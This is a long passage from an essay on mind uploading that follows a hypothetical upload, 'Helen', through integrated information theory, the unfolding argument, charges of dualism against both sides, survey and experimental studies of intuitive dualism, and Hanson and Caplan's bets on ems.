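3. Find the cut that does the least damage for the number of connections it severs. The damage from that cut is the system's *integrated information*, written φ. If some cut does no damage at all, φ is zero.
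4. Do the same for every set of units that overlaps with the first. Only the set with the highest φ is conscious.
5. Describe all the causes and effects within that set. Their arrangement is supposed to determine what the experience is like, and their total, written Φ, how much of it there is.

In a *feed-forward* system, signals travel in one direction only, so "cutting" the influence of later units on earlier ones changes nothing, and φ is zero. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), such a system cannot be conscious. The paper describes three small circuits that could each run a tollbooth, opening the gate after eight coins. They behave identically, but two of them have the same φ and very different values of Φ.

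Supporters of the theory, including Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, conclude that an ordinary computer would experience next to nothing even while perfectly simulating a human brain. Only physical units count, which in a computer are the transistors. Each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the numbers that represent Helen's neurons affect each other only through the processor. On the theory's rules, the machine therefore breaks up into many small groups with little integration, and no large conscious whole corresponds to Helen's brain. Loading a different program changes the voltages but not the wiring, so the result should be much the same whether the computer runs Helen's upload or a spreadsheet. Nobody can calculate φ for a whole chip, because there are too many possible cuts, so this conclusion rests on small examples and on the general layout of computers.

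*From cacophony to hierarchy* explains that, under the theory, a silicon chip with the same internal causal structure as a brain would have the same consciousness. A supporter could therefore accept that Helen's upload was conscious on a machine whose physical parts were connected like her neurons, but deny it on an ordinary computer, even if both gave identical answers.

### Unfolding a network

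Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) attack the theory at this point in *The unfolding argument*. Their argument depends on the fact that for any system with feedback, there is a system without feedback that behaves the same way. A very small network can illustrate this.

Suppose two units, A and B, control a lamp, and both are off at the start. At each step, B copies the state A had at the previous step. A is on if exactly one of two things is true: B was on at the previous step, or somebody is pressing a button now. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for the button at the first three steps (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and let ⊕ mean "exactly one of these is 1".

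| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x₁ | 0 |
| 2 | x₂ | x₁ |
| 3 | x₁ ⊕ x₃ | x₂ |

The lamp shows A's state at the third step. It lights if somebody pressed the button at exactly one of steps 1 and 3. A and B influence each other, so any cut between them affects the system, and φ is above zero.

An engineer could do the same job with three units in a row. The first registers the button at step 1. The second copies the first at step 2. The third comes on at step 3 if either the second was on or somebody is pressing the button, but not both. The lamp still responds as before to each of the eight possible series of presses, but no unit influences an earlier one, so φ is zero. The original network used A at step 1 and again at step 3, whereas the new one has a separate unit for each use. *Time consciousness* points out that such unfolding adds layers in space without changing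 the timing, since both networks receive their inputs and give their outputs at the same moments.

If one unit per neuron and steps of a millisecond were enough, unfolding a brain over a life of eighty years would take about 2 × 10²³ units, roughly the number of molecules in a teaspoon of water. Such a network would be far smaller than Block's lookup table, but nobody is likely to build it. The argument does not really need it, because if supporters of integrated information theory are right about computers, an ideal upload on an ordinary computer would also behave exactly like Helen with almost no integrated information.

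The possibility of unfolding leads Doerig and colleagues to a dilemma:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report or do.
2. For any system with feedback, there could be a feed-forward system with the same inputs and outputs.
3. The two would give the same reports, so no experiment that relies on reports could tell them apart.
4. Measuring their inner activity would not help, because the experiment is supposed to find out which inner activity goes with consciousness.

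If experimenters pressed on Helen's wrist and on the wrist of an unfolded version of her, both would say that it hurts. If the experimenters trusted both reports, they would have to conclude that integrated information theory is false, because it implies that the unfolded Helen feels nothing. If the theory's supporters reply that the unfolded Helen's report doesn't count, they can dismiss any report that conflicts with their theory. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are "either false or outside the realm of science". These theories include *recurrent processing theory*, according to which consciousness requires signals to loop back within the brain.

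### Looking inside

The obvious reply is to look inside the systems. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps, using two artificial networks. One has four noisy units with feedback and a φ of 0.28 bits, and the other is a feed-forward chain with a φ of zero. For any given input, both networks have exactly the same output probabilities two steps later, so no number of trials that only set the input and read that output can tell them apart. But an experimenter who also records one internal unit can expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer after about 17 trials. Recording all four units cuts that to about four trials.

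Partial access can still mislead. When He and colleagues left one of four units unrecorded, the same data could fit any value of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits. In one network, an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability also lowers φ from 1.13 bits to 0.33, although the full structure of causes and effects, which is supposed to determine the experience, hardly changes.

So scientists can find out which system has the feedback, and in small networks they can often measure its integrated information (φ). The difference is physical and open to experiment, as Bernice said about neurons and robots. But measuring φ doesn't show that it has anything to do with consciousness.

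To establish that, supporters of the theory need cases in which they already know who is conscious, starting with human beings. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a defence along these lines, which holds that it is fair to use what we know about a person's insides when comparing her with a black box, and that Doerig and colleagues assumed from the start that only behaviour and function matter. Scientists could then compare φ in people who are awake with φ in people under anaesthesia. If it always fell when people lost consciousness, that would be some evidence for the theory. But functionalists also expect anaesthesia to remove consciousness. The two theories disagree about systems like the upload, whose function stays the same while its φ drops, and the reports of those systems are in dispute.

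Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that this defence undermines itself. The theory's starting points come from what people say about their own experience. If consciousness can appear or disappear without affecting these reports, they argue, it is epiphenomenal and nobody can trust the reports, including the ones the theory is based on.

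The charge of epiphenomenalism is too strong, for the same reason as with the kettles. The feedback in Helen's brain helps to produce her report, even if a different mechanism could produce the same report in another system. But Herzog and colleagues are right that the unfolded Helen would describe her experience as unified and specific, just as Helen does. These descriptions may be true of Helen, and she may know that they are, but they cannot show anyone else that integrated information makes the difference.

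*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) extends the objection by taking a small network with feedback and constructing a feed-forward network that goes through the same sequence of overall states, with different labels. It argues that any difference in experience between the two networks has no effect on the computation. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) accepts that two systems can match in this way, but explains that their parts may still interact very differently, which interfering with individual parts could reveal. Whether that difference matters to experience depends on how much detail a theory of consciousness should include, and functionalists have to decide this too. *When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that the theories under attack may be compatible with functionalism, since they require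 an abstract network structure that non-biological systems could also have. On that reading, Doerig and colleagues are defending a less detailed version of functionalism against a more detailed one.

### Who else believes in hidden differences?

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) attributes the problem to the fact that integrated information need not go with any particular behaviour. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel showed in 2021 that most other theories of consciousness have a similar problem. An experiment on such a theory compares what the theory predicts about a subject's experience from data about her brain with what the experimenters infer about it from her reports or behaviour. Suppose that engineers could replace her brain's workings with different ones and keep all her reports the same. The prediction would change but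 the inference would not, so the theory must be wrong about at least one of the two systems. Kleiner and Hoel call this a substitution. If one is always possible, the theory is already false before anybody does an experiment. If instead the theory's predictions depend only on behaviour, so that they can never differ from the inferences, no experiment could count against it.

One could avoid the first result by refusing to trust reports from systems that engineers have altered. The theory might then be true, but one could not test it on those systems. Kleiner and Hoel think a testable theory's predictions would have to be tied to reports in some cases but not in all.

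Functionalism about experience faces the same difficulty. A functionalist who thinks Helen's upload is conscious will usually deny that Block's lookup table is, although the table would answer every question exactly as the upload does. The functionalist is relying on a difference in how the two work, and nothing either of them says could confirm that this difference matters to experience. If believing in differences in consciousness that behaviour never shows is a kind of dualism, then everyone except behaviourists is a dualist, including the functionalist.

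## Are the defenders of uploading the real dualists?

In 1980, long before Friedman's comment on Econlib, Searle accused the other side of dualism. His target was *strong AI*, his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. The same program can run on many different machines, and Searle wrote that, on the strong AI view, it could even run on a Cartesian soul or a Hegelian world spirit. If having a mind only requires running the right program, the brain is one of many things that could run it, and its chemistry doesn't matter. He concluded that strong AI depends on "the dualistic assumption that where the mind is concerned the brain doesn't matter".

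Searle knew that AI researchers often denounced dualism, and he thought this hid their own dualism from them. He admitted that, unlike Descartes, they did not believe in two kinds of substance. But he thought they shared Descartes's view that what is specifically mental has no essential connection with the actual properties of the brain.

Applied to Helen, the accusation becomes an argument:

1. Helen's mind could leave her brain and run on a computer.
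2. Anything that can leave one body and run on another is distinct from both.
3. A mind that is distinct from every body it runs on is a non-physical thing.
4. Therefore anyone who believes in uploading is a dualist.

The mistake is in step 3. Suppose two friends start a game of chess on a wooden board in a café. At closing time they write down the position, and the next day they finish the game at home on a plastic board. The game is not identical to either board, but nobody thinks a non-physical thing left the café overnight. The game needs something physical, but not any particular board. Descartes thought that a mind could exist without any body. A functionalist who is also a physicalist thinks that Helen's mind can exist only while some physical system has the right organisation.

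Functionalism is compatible with a kind of dualism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but functionalists need not be dualists. If a clock is anything that tells the time, a ghost that called out the hours would be a clock, but people who accept this definition don't have to believe in ghosts.

Searle also allowed that a mind might arise from a chemistry unlike ours. One commentator in the same issue of the journal thought this undermined his position, because to recognise a mind in silicon, Searle would need an abstract description of what it had in common with a human mind. Searle could reply that he would be describing a physical power, not a program. But the causal organisation of Helen's brain, meaning which neurons make which others fire, is as physical as its chemistry. Functionalists who care about that organisation therefore do think the actual properties of the brain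 matter.

Another commentator, who defended the mind-brain identity theory and admired Searle's paper, agreed that functionalism is a kind of dualism, but called it a "form-content dualism", in which only the form counts, rather than a division between the mental and the physical. This description is fairer, but it makes the accusation much milder. A reef knot has the same form in string as in rope, and people can distinguish a knot from its string without thinking that knots are non-physical. The same commentator complained that functionalists do away with everything genuinely mental. If so, they are not adding a mental ingredient to the physical world.

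### Software and hardware

In SelfAwarePatterns' *The dualism of mind uploading* (2014), a blogger who works in computing recalls the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci's objection that uploading implies dualism. The blogger answers that computers have their own dualism, between software and hardware. Someone can point to a device that runs an operating system or a box that holds it, but not to the operating system itself. The same system can exist as magnetic marks on a disk, radio waves during a download and transistor states while it runs.

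The blogger therefore calls software "non-physical", which concedes too much. Software differs from hardware roughly as a dance differs from the dancers, but everything on that list is physical, and if all of it disappeared, no software would be left.

Brains don't divide neatly into software and hardware. SelfAwarePatterns points out that a computer can load and clear a program, but a brain has no port for loading or removing a personality. Brains also store information where they process it, so changing what Helen remembers means changing her synapses. Searle also objected that a brain produces its mental states, whereas a computer doesn't produce its program.

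Defenders of uploading can accept all this, because they don't have to say that the mind is the brain's software. Engineers would write a program that models Helen's brain instead of extracting one from it. An emulator similarly runs old games on a new computer by imitating the chips of the original console. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether the model would have a mind, but uploading doesn't require anything non-physical to move from her skull to the machine.

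The computer scientist Jaron Lanier finds "mystical dualism" even in the belief that software exists. In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, he argues that things are computers only by human standards, which resembles Searle's and Lerchner's arguments about interpreters. If he is right, Helen's upload runs a program only because people treat it as running one. That would be a reason to doubt that the upload has a mind, whether or not the defenders of uploading are dualists.

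Pigliucci also published a reply to Chalmers in 2014. John Danaher assessed it on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the objections he describes do not depend on calling anyone a dualist. Pigliucci doubts that consciousness is a computation. He cites Jerry Fodor, who thought that only some mental processes are computational and that consciousness is not one of them. Pigliucci adds that people misread the Church-Turing thesis, the thesis that a simple kind of computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure. This does not imply that everything a machine does is such a procedure, let alone everything a brain does. Danaher replies that Pigliucci gives none of Fodor's reasons and has too narrow an idea of computation.

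Danaher is more sympathetic to Pigliucci's argument, similar to Cao's, that most materials could not do everything a neuron does. Danaher restates it roughly like this: a conscious upload is possible only if we know how to build a functional isomorph of a brain, and we do not know how, so a conscious upload is not possible. In this form the argument fails, because nobody in 1800 knew how to build an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes were possible. From our ignorance we can conclude only that we don't know whether a conscious upload is possible. Pigliucci also considers it an open question whether silicon neurons could do everything a neuron does. If they might, then believing that a mind could exist in another material isn't enough to make somebody a dualist.

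### Is "pattern" another word for "soul"?

Other critics base the charge on the language defenders of uploading use. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a simulation, a few neurons at a time, until the patient's mind had moved to a machine. He thought a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, and wrote, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly."

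The physicist Mark Gubrud attacked this passage in 2010 on a blog of the American magazine *The New Atlantis*. In his view, "pattern", "process" and "essence" are new names for the soul, since each stands for something that carries a person's true identity and can leave the body. He compared uploading to a voodoo priest imprisoning a soul in a doll.

But Gubrud's own account of information shows how uploading could work without a soul. He says that to transfer information is to measure one physical thing and make related changes in another, and that nobody could tell pure information, with no matter or energy to carry it, from nothing at all. Defenders of uploading can agree, since engineers would make Helen's upload by measuring one physical thing and changing another.

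The philosopher Patrick Hopkins made a similar case at a Harvard conference that year. Hopkins is a transhumanist, who wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and he told Gubrud that he would love to be uploaded. According to The New Atlantis (2010), he objected that people talk about the mind as a thing that is inside the brain and can move to a computer. He said that a pattern is a way of organising matter, so nobody can take it out and move it. In another post for IEET, Danaher illustrates the reasoning with a tennis ball, which somebody can carry from one end of a court to the other only because the ball is not the court. If the mind *is* the brain, nobody can carry it out of the brain.

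Danaher objects that many physicalists, including functionalists, do not think the mind is identical to the brain, and that "transfer" may be only a figure of speech. Hopkins had already considered the second objection, and thinks that defenders of uploading need to mean "transfer" literally, because they hope to survive, and copying a mind doesn't move it. Danaher sees some merit in this reply, but suggests that a mind might be like a gene as the biologist Richard Dawkins describes it, a piece of information that lasts through many bodies.

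By now the argument is about whether Helen would survive, not whether her upload would have a mind. As The New Atlantis notes, Hopkins assumes that a machine could be conscious and very like an existing person. Gubrud accepts that uploading is possible in principle but expects it to kill the original. Both could therefore agree that Helen's upload is conscious and deny only that it is Helen.

The hope of surviving as an upload may involve belief in something like a soul. Weir argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that the usual reason for wanting to become a non-biological being makes sense only on a "nonreductive" view of identity, on which being the same person is more than having the right physical and psychological connections to an earlier person. But someone can expect uploads to have minds without expecting anyone to survive as an upload.

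In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) applies the charge to minds as well as to survival. He argues that uploading presupposes "a particular kind of Cartesian substance dualism", in which the mind is information that can always be separated from the body. Some enthusiasts extend this idea to everything, and one calls living things "walking algorithms". Hauskeller calls this broader view *information idealism*. Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* describes his accusation as provocative but perhaps fair.

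Hauskeller's main objection is that having a mind involves awareness, and awareness is a particular way of processing information, not the information itself. This is a good reply to the view that a file on a disk has experiences. But functionalists also think that what matters is how a system processes information, and they expect a good upload to process it the same way the brain does. Hauskeller believes that electronic circuits process it differently. He accepts that philosophy alone can't settle whether that difference matters to consciousness.

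Hauskeller's own language could also be taken for dualism. He suggests that the brain may not produce the mind but only make it possible, much as a window lets us see outside. Painting the window black stops us from seeing through it, but this doesn't show that the window produced our sight. Believers in souls have used similar comparisons, but Hauskeller doesn't mean a soul, since he thinks that consciousness involves the whole living person and her surroundings. It would be a mistake to call him a dualist because of this metaphor, and it may also be a mistake to call Moravec one because of his.

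### Books, paintings and faxes

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) asks what a mind would have to be for anyone to upload it. As a child, he wondered how his father's fax machine could send a piece of paper down a telephone line, and why the paper was still there afterwards. He later realised that the machine could transmit only the information on the paper, which it sent as instructions for printing a duplicate.

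Goldwater argues that a mind can move to a computer only if it is an *abstract object*, something that can have instances in many places at once. A novel is an abstract object, so it survives if somebody scans the pages and then destroys them, whereas scanning a painting and burning the canvas leaves only an image.

Goldwater notes that information, like a soul, is distinct from the body in a way that makes it conceivable for it to move to another body. Abstract objects are not physical, but if that were enough to prove the critics right, anyone who distinguishes a novel from its printed copies would be a dualist too. A more serious worry, which Goldwater attributes to the philosopher Eric Olson, is that abstract objects don't do anything. A novel can't break its wrist, for example. Goldwater suggests that the physical copies could do things on the abstract object's behalf, just as Descartes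 could truly say "I run" although only his body ran.

Defenders of uploading have a simpler answer, which uses the distinction between *types* and *tokens*. The word "banana" has three letters if we count types (b, a and n) and six if we count tokens. On a printed page, each token is a patch of ink. Similarly, Helen's brain and her upload could be two tokens of one type, where the type is the pattern they share and each token is a physical process with that pattern. Only a token could be in pain, because only a token is a process that actually happens. Functionalists who believe that the upload has a mind therefore believe in a second token, which is a physical process in the chips.

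Treating minds as tokens also helps with counting them. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* (2017) argues that the real difficulty for uploading is how to tell minds apart once they are only "immaterial formal patterns". If each mind is a token, two computers running Helen's upload in separate rooms have two minds with the same pattern. In an example of Hauskeller's that fits this answer, two people read *Ulysses* at the same speed and think about nothing else. Their minds have the same contents, but there are still two minds.

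None of this shows that uploading would transfer Helen herself to a computer. If she is a token, her upload is a different token. If she is a type, she could be in two places at once, which Goldwater thinks contradicts the leading theories of personal identity. Chalmers hoped that she could survive if surgeons replaced her brain with silicon gradually, for example by 1% a month. Goldwater objects that this is not uploading, just as replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit is not faxing it. Someone who says that Helen herself travels because her pattern does is treating a type as a particular thing. The critics of Moravec's language are right to object to this mistake, but people who claim only that the upload has a mind do not make it.

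### Is anything in the brain green?

Mitchell_Porter (2012), in *Does functionalism imply dualism?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases the charge on how experience feels. Functionalists say that seeing green is a pattern of activity in the brain, but the brain consists of colourless particles. They must either explain how the pattern is actually green or say that nothing is green at any level of reality. If they just add the greenness to the physical pattern, they become dualists.

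Several readers disagreed. One answered that an experience of something green doesn't itself have to be green. Another replied that the post only restated the *hard problem of consciousness*, the question of why physical processes are accompanied by experience. Every theory faces that problem, the reader argued, and functionalists don't become dualists by failing to solve it. The post's argument would also count against identity theorists, who reject uploads, because neurons are no more green than chips are.

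A better test is to ask functionalists about the cases on which dualists and physicalists disagree. Would an atom-for-atom copy of Helen have to feel pain, whatever the laws of nature were? Could her mind continue if nothing physical supported it? However much they talk about patterns, functionalists who are physicalists give the usual physicalist answers, yes to the first question and no to the second.

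### The two charges side by side

| | Charge against people who reject uploads | Charge against people who defend them |
|---|---|---|
| What "dualism" means | Believing in a non-physical ingredient that copying leaves behind | Believing that a mind does not depend on the brain's particular material |
| What accusers need to show | No physical difference between neurons and chips could matter to the mind | Anything that can exist in several materials is non-physical |
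| A case that causes trouble | A quartz watch keeps the same time as a clockwork one but has no mainspring | A game of chess continues on another board |

Physicalism leaves open whether the material matters, so a physicalist can either accept Helen's upload or reject it. In making their charges, Friedman assumes that physicalists can't think the material matters, and Searle assumes that they must. If both assumptions were right, a physicalist could neither accept the upload nor reject it.

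Much of the dispute is about what "dualism" means, and settling that would not show whether an upload feels pain. If dualism is only the belief in non-physical things or properties, a person can accept or reject uploads without being a dualist. If it is any distinction between a mind and the material it is made of, functionalists are dualists by definition, but so is anyone who distinguishes a knot from its string in the same way.

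Some beliefs about uploads are dualist on either definition. Suppose scanning destroys Helen's brain, and the engineers keep the data on a disk for a year before they run it. A functionalist would say Helen has no experiences during that year, because nothing is running. Somebody who worries that she might get bored is imagining a mind that has experiences without any physical process.

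## Do people who reject uploads think like dualists?

Someone can worry that Helen will get bored on the disk without ever claiming that minds are non-physical. Perhaps "implicit" dualism means this kind of thinking. The charge would then be the psychological claim that people reject uploads because they picture the mind as separate from the body, whatever they say they believe. Psychologists can test part of that claim.

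### Copying a hamster

A physicalist has to say that an atom-for-atom copy of a conscious creature is conscious too, so people's answers about such copies may reveal hidden dualism. The psychologist Bruce Hood explained in HuffPost that young children are bad at thought experiments, so his team staged one. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine with lights and buzzers that could supposedly duplicate anything. They told the children that a live hamster had a blue heart, a broken tooth and a marble in its stomach. The children then gave the hamster memories by showing it a picture, whispering their names to it and tickling it. When an identical-looking hamster appeared in the machine's other box, the children thought it shared more of the first hamster's physical features than its memories.

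Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, gave adults a written scenario in which a machine scans a hamster called Jimmy down to the last atom and builds a "100% identical" copy. Participants rated whether six physical descriptions of Jimmy (such as having a scar on his back) and six mental ones (such as being afraid of a cruel lab intern) were true of the copy, from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). In later studies, the machine copied a human scientist or a robot, or the original hamster was destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere.

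| What the machine produced | Participants | Physical features | Mental features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a named hamster | 98 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Copy of an unnamed hamster | 58 | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| Copy of a human scientist | 67 | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| Copy of a robot | 55 | 5.93 | 5.94 |
| Hamster rebuilt from new molecules | 83 | 6.15 | 5.30 |
| Hamster rebuilt from its own molecules | 67 | 6.47 | 6.10 |

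Participants thought the robot's "mental" features, which were abilities such as solving a maths puzzle, copied as well as its body did, so they were not just suspicious of copying machines. In the first study, even the people who rated the two hamsters as physically equal, about 30% of the total, gave the copy lower mental ratings, by 1.15 points on average.

The effect was smaller when people were able or encouraged to think carefully. Forstmann and Burgmer asked 73 people to remember a string of characters while they answered. The gap between the copy's physical and mental ratings was 0.90 points for those with an easy string ("1234567") and 1.77 for those with a hard one ("n63#m1Q"). In two further studies, German students showed a larger gap after writing about a time when their intuition had served them well than after writing about careful reasoning. In the second of these, with 108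 students, the gap was 3.39 after writing about intuition and 2.50 after writing about reasoning. These students' stated views on mind and body correlated only weakly with their answers about the hamster (0.17 on one measure and 0.22 on another), though one of the measures was not very reliable. People seem able to sincerely state one view of the mind and answer according to another, as the charge of implicit dualism requires.

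But the intuition is mild. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average people leaned towards saying that the copied scientist kept the original's mental features. Some of these features depend on the past. One description said that Jimmy the hamster vividly remembers his sister, but a copy of him made a second ago has never met her. A physicalist might deny that the copy *remembers* her, just as a perfect forgery of an El Greco doesn't have the original's price. This would also help explain why people were more willing to attribute mental features to a hamster rebuilt from its own molecules. But dependence on the past can't easily explain doubts about the copy's skills, and in the first study people's ratings of all six mental features tended to rise and fall together.

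Forstmann and Burgmer think people treat the mind as an essence tied to particular bits of matter, which is not quite what Descartes believed. Hodge, in *Are humans intuitive dualists?*, disputes that people are naturally Cartesian dualists and thinks many of the same objections apply to other forms of dualism.

None of the participants rated an upload. Searle and Seth could accept that the copied scientist is conscious, because the copy has a living brain. Someone who gave that copy the highest ratings but rejected Helen's upload would be objecting to the chips, while someone who gave the copy low ratings might be rejecting the upload for dualist reasons. Researchers would have to ask the same people about both cases to find out how common each attitude is.

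### Physicalists who talk like dualists

Mazor (2025), in *Mind-body dualism as social signalling*, finds traces of dualism even among scientists who call themselves physicalists. He cites an analysis by Uri Maoz and Liad Mudrik, who found sentences such as "The brain decides when you will experience pain" in neuroscience papers and textbooks. Mazor asks who the "you" in this sentence is. He admits that he, too, though trained in neuroscience, can't resist the intuition that his actions come from more than electrochemical events.

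The wording is weak evidence, since astronomers also say that the sun rises. "You" may just mean the whole person, as it does when a doctor says that your stomach is keeping you awake. Mazor's admission is better evidence that physicalists have dualist intuitions, but it also shows that someone can notice such an intuition and decline to rely on it.

He describes several theories of where the intuition comes from. The anthropologist Ernest Becker thought that belief in a soul helps people cope with the fear of death. According to Iris Berent and Paul Bloom, one of the hamster researchers, people predict objects with one mental model and agents with another, and the two models clash. Michael Graziano thinks the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which represents attention as an immaterial force. Mazor suggests that people hold dualist beliefs because *expressing* them benefits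 the speaker. People care about others to the extent that they think others can feel, so listeners can use what someone says about minds to predict how that person is likely to treat them.

Dualism could be true even if one of these theories is right, but the theories can weaken the intuition as evidence. If fear of death would make people believe in souls whether or not souls existed, the popularity of the belief is little evidence that souls exist. The same reasoning applies to the impression that anything that cries out must be in pain, if people evolved to have that impression because it helped them get on with each other. The origin of a sceptic's doubts does not refute the sceptic's arguments either. Block's point about electrical and chemical signals would be equally strong or weak however he had come to think of it.

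### What philosophers say

Philosophers have had more practice with these cases. In October and November 2020, the PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 of them, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. The table leaves out less common answers.

| Topic | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3% |
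| Zombies | Conceivable but impossible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4% |
| The Chinese room | Doesn't understand 67.1%, understands 17.8% |
| Replacing a brain with a digital emulation | Death 54.2%, survival 27.5% |
| Teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter | Death 40.1%, survival 35.2% |
| Some future AI systems are conscious | Accept 39.2%, reject 26.8% |

The uploading question was about survival, so a philosopher who answered "death" may still think the emulation would be a conscious person. The teletransporter produces somebody with an ordinary living brain, and 40% called teletransportation death too. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many philosophers who think uploading is death therefore seem to think the same of any copying. Doubts about computers may explain some of the difference between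 that 40% and the 54% who called uploading death.

If the charge of implicit dualism were right about philosophers, dualists should be much more likely than physicalists to reject uploads. The survey's published list of the strongest correlations between answers, which goes down to 0.35, has no entry linking dualism or physicalism to uploading. It does link answering "survival" on the uploading question to psychological theories of personal identity and to the belief that AI systems can be conscious, at 0.36 each. Dualists were less likely to say that the Chinese room understands (a correlation of −0.35). That fits the charge, but at this size of correlation, dualism accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in answers about the room.

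Many physicalists must agree with the dualists about the room. In the survey, 51.9% of philosophers are physicalists and 67.1% deny that the room understands, so at least 19% of all philosophers must be in both groups, assuming that similar people answered both questions. Friedman would have to call all of them confused. The survey can't rule that out, but these philosophers have thought about physicalism and know that they accept it.

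### Practitioners and the public

People who work on preserving the dead are more favorable to uploading. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* asked whether the best possible emulation would be a genuine revival "and allow for continuity of experience". Of 22 respondents, 13 mostly or fully expected it would and 3 leaned that way. Four mostly or fully expected it would not, one leaned that way, and one was unsure.

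The sample was far from random, since the researchers invited 46 people from their own networks and from the speakers at a biostasis conference, and let respondents pass the questionnaire on. They warn that such people are likely to be optimistic about their field. They also cite a survey of cryonicists in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. A "yes" implies that the emulation would have experiences, but a "no", as with the philosophers, might mean only that the original person would not survive.

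The closest evidence linking belief in souls to resistance to uploading comes from the general public. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,007 people. Those who believed in a soul or an afterlife, and who also felt strongly that their lives mattered, were the least likely to morally approve of uploading. But people can disapprove of uploading without thinking that uploads have no minds. A believer might expect Helen's upload to be fully conscious and still think she was wrong to give up heaven for it.

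Other influences on attitudes to uploading have no obvious connection to dualism. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* reports that sensitivity to disgust and concern for purity help predict who condemns the technology. Older people condemn it more, and familiarity with science fiction seems to make people more accepting.

### If it quacks like a mind

Hanson expects people to accept uploads once they meet some. In *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests* (Overcoming Bias, 2017), he based this prediction on a 2007 study by the psychologists Gray, Gray and Wegner. In the study, 2,400 people compared 13 characters on 18 mental capacities, such as pain, memory and self-control, and made six other judgements, such as which character they would rather save from destruction. A single factor, meaning one underlying score that predicts many ratings at once, explained 88% of the variation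 in the capacities. The researchers called this factor "experience". A second factor, which they called "agency", explained another 8%.

Hanson concludes that ordinary people apply the same "duck test" to every kind of mental capacity by adding up surface clues. If he is right, they judge minds more like behaviourists than dualists, and an upload as articulate as Helen would soon win them over.

Caplan pointed out on Econlib (2017) that the study included a robot, which scored almost zero on experience. A dead body scored higher, and every living character made of biochemicals scored at least at the midpoint. Hanson replied that the robot, Kismet, could do little more than make faces and babble, and that respondents had probably judged its abilities correctly. He thought expecting every robot to get the same rating was like expecting all two-legged creatures to rate as low as a Barbie doll.

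The study can't settle this, because its only machine was also bad at most of the things people were rating. The single large factor doesn't show that material is irrelevant either, because people who distrusted silicon might rate a machine lower on every capacity, as Hanson acknowledges. Forstmann and Burgmer's work offers slight evidence that not everyone dismisses machines. In a preliminary test, 23% of those who read a plain description of a robot said it had a mind, compared with 95% for a human scientist. *Feeling robots and human zombies* suggests that human-looking robots may unsettle people because they seem to have human minds, so unease about an upload might come from seeing a mind in it.

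### Betting on ems

Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on a larger survey that included characters like the robots in the television series *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica*. He predicted that people would see them as creatures they should avoid hurting. These characters would be a fairer test than Kismet, though human actors play them and the scriptwriters encourage viewers to sympathise with them.

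Caplan had earlier been willing to bet Hanson about minds, in *A Philosophical Bet*, but he declined this offer. He explained on Econlib that he puts little trust in any one academic paper, especially on a strange topic, and that he didn't see what the survey had to do with how people would treat ems. He added that what people say in surveys predicts little about what they do, and that most people who endorse vegetarianism, for example, don't practise it.

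Caplan instead proposed a bet about legal rights. He predicted that no country with more than 10 million people will give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States will not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay Caplan at once, and Caplan would owe Hanson money if either prediction proved wrong while both men were alive.

These terms test behaviour, as Caplan wanted, but they are a poor test of belief. American law once enforced slavery on people who plainly had minds, so Caplan could win even if everybody thought ems were conscious. He could also win if nobody built an em in time. Hanson's survey would have measured belief more directly, although people can be wrong about which characters have feelings.

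A few days later Caplan offered to bet on a repeat of the original study with an em added. He predicted that the em would score below 0.6 for experience on a scale from 0 to 1, where a fetus scores about 0.5, but he would stake at most $500 at even odds. He and Hanson did not agree on terms. Hanson didn't like the bet and doubted that the next few surveys would include an em, since most people have never heard of one.

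## What makes a mind a person, and how should an upload be treated while we are unsure?

People who agreed that Helen's upload felt pain could still disagree about whether it was a person. Olson writes in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that a dog lacks mental properties a person needs, such as self-consciousness. The charge of implicit dualism rests on the assumption that Helen is a person because of her mind, so anything with the same mind must be a person too. Whether that is right depends on what makes somebody a person, and philosophers have given very different answers.

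### Thinking, talking and giving reasons

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke distinguished persons from human beings. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, he defined a person as a thinking being that has reason and can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. He retold a story about a parrot in Brazil that answered a prince's questions and told him it looked after chickens. Locke suggested that if all parrots of that kind talked like this, people would regard them as rational animals but still call them parrots. By his definition, a parrot that could also reflect on itself would be a person without being human.

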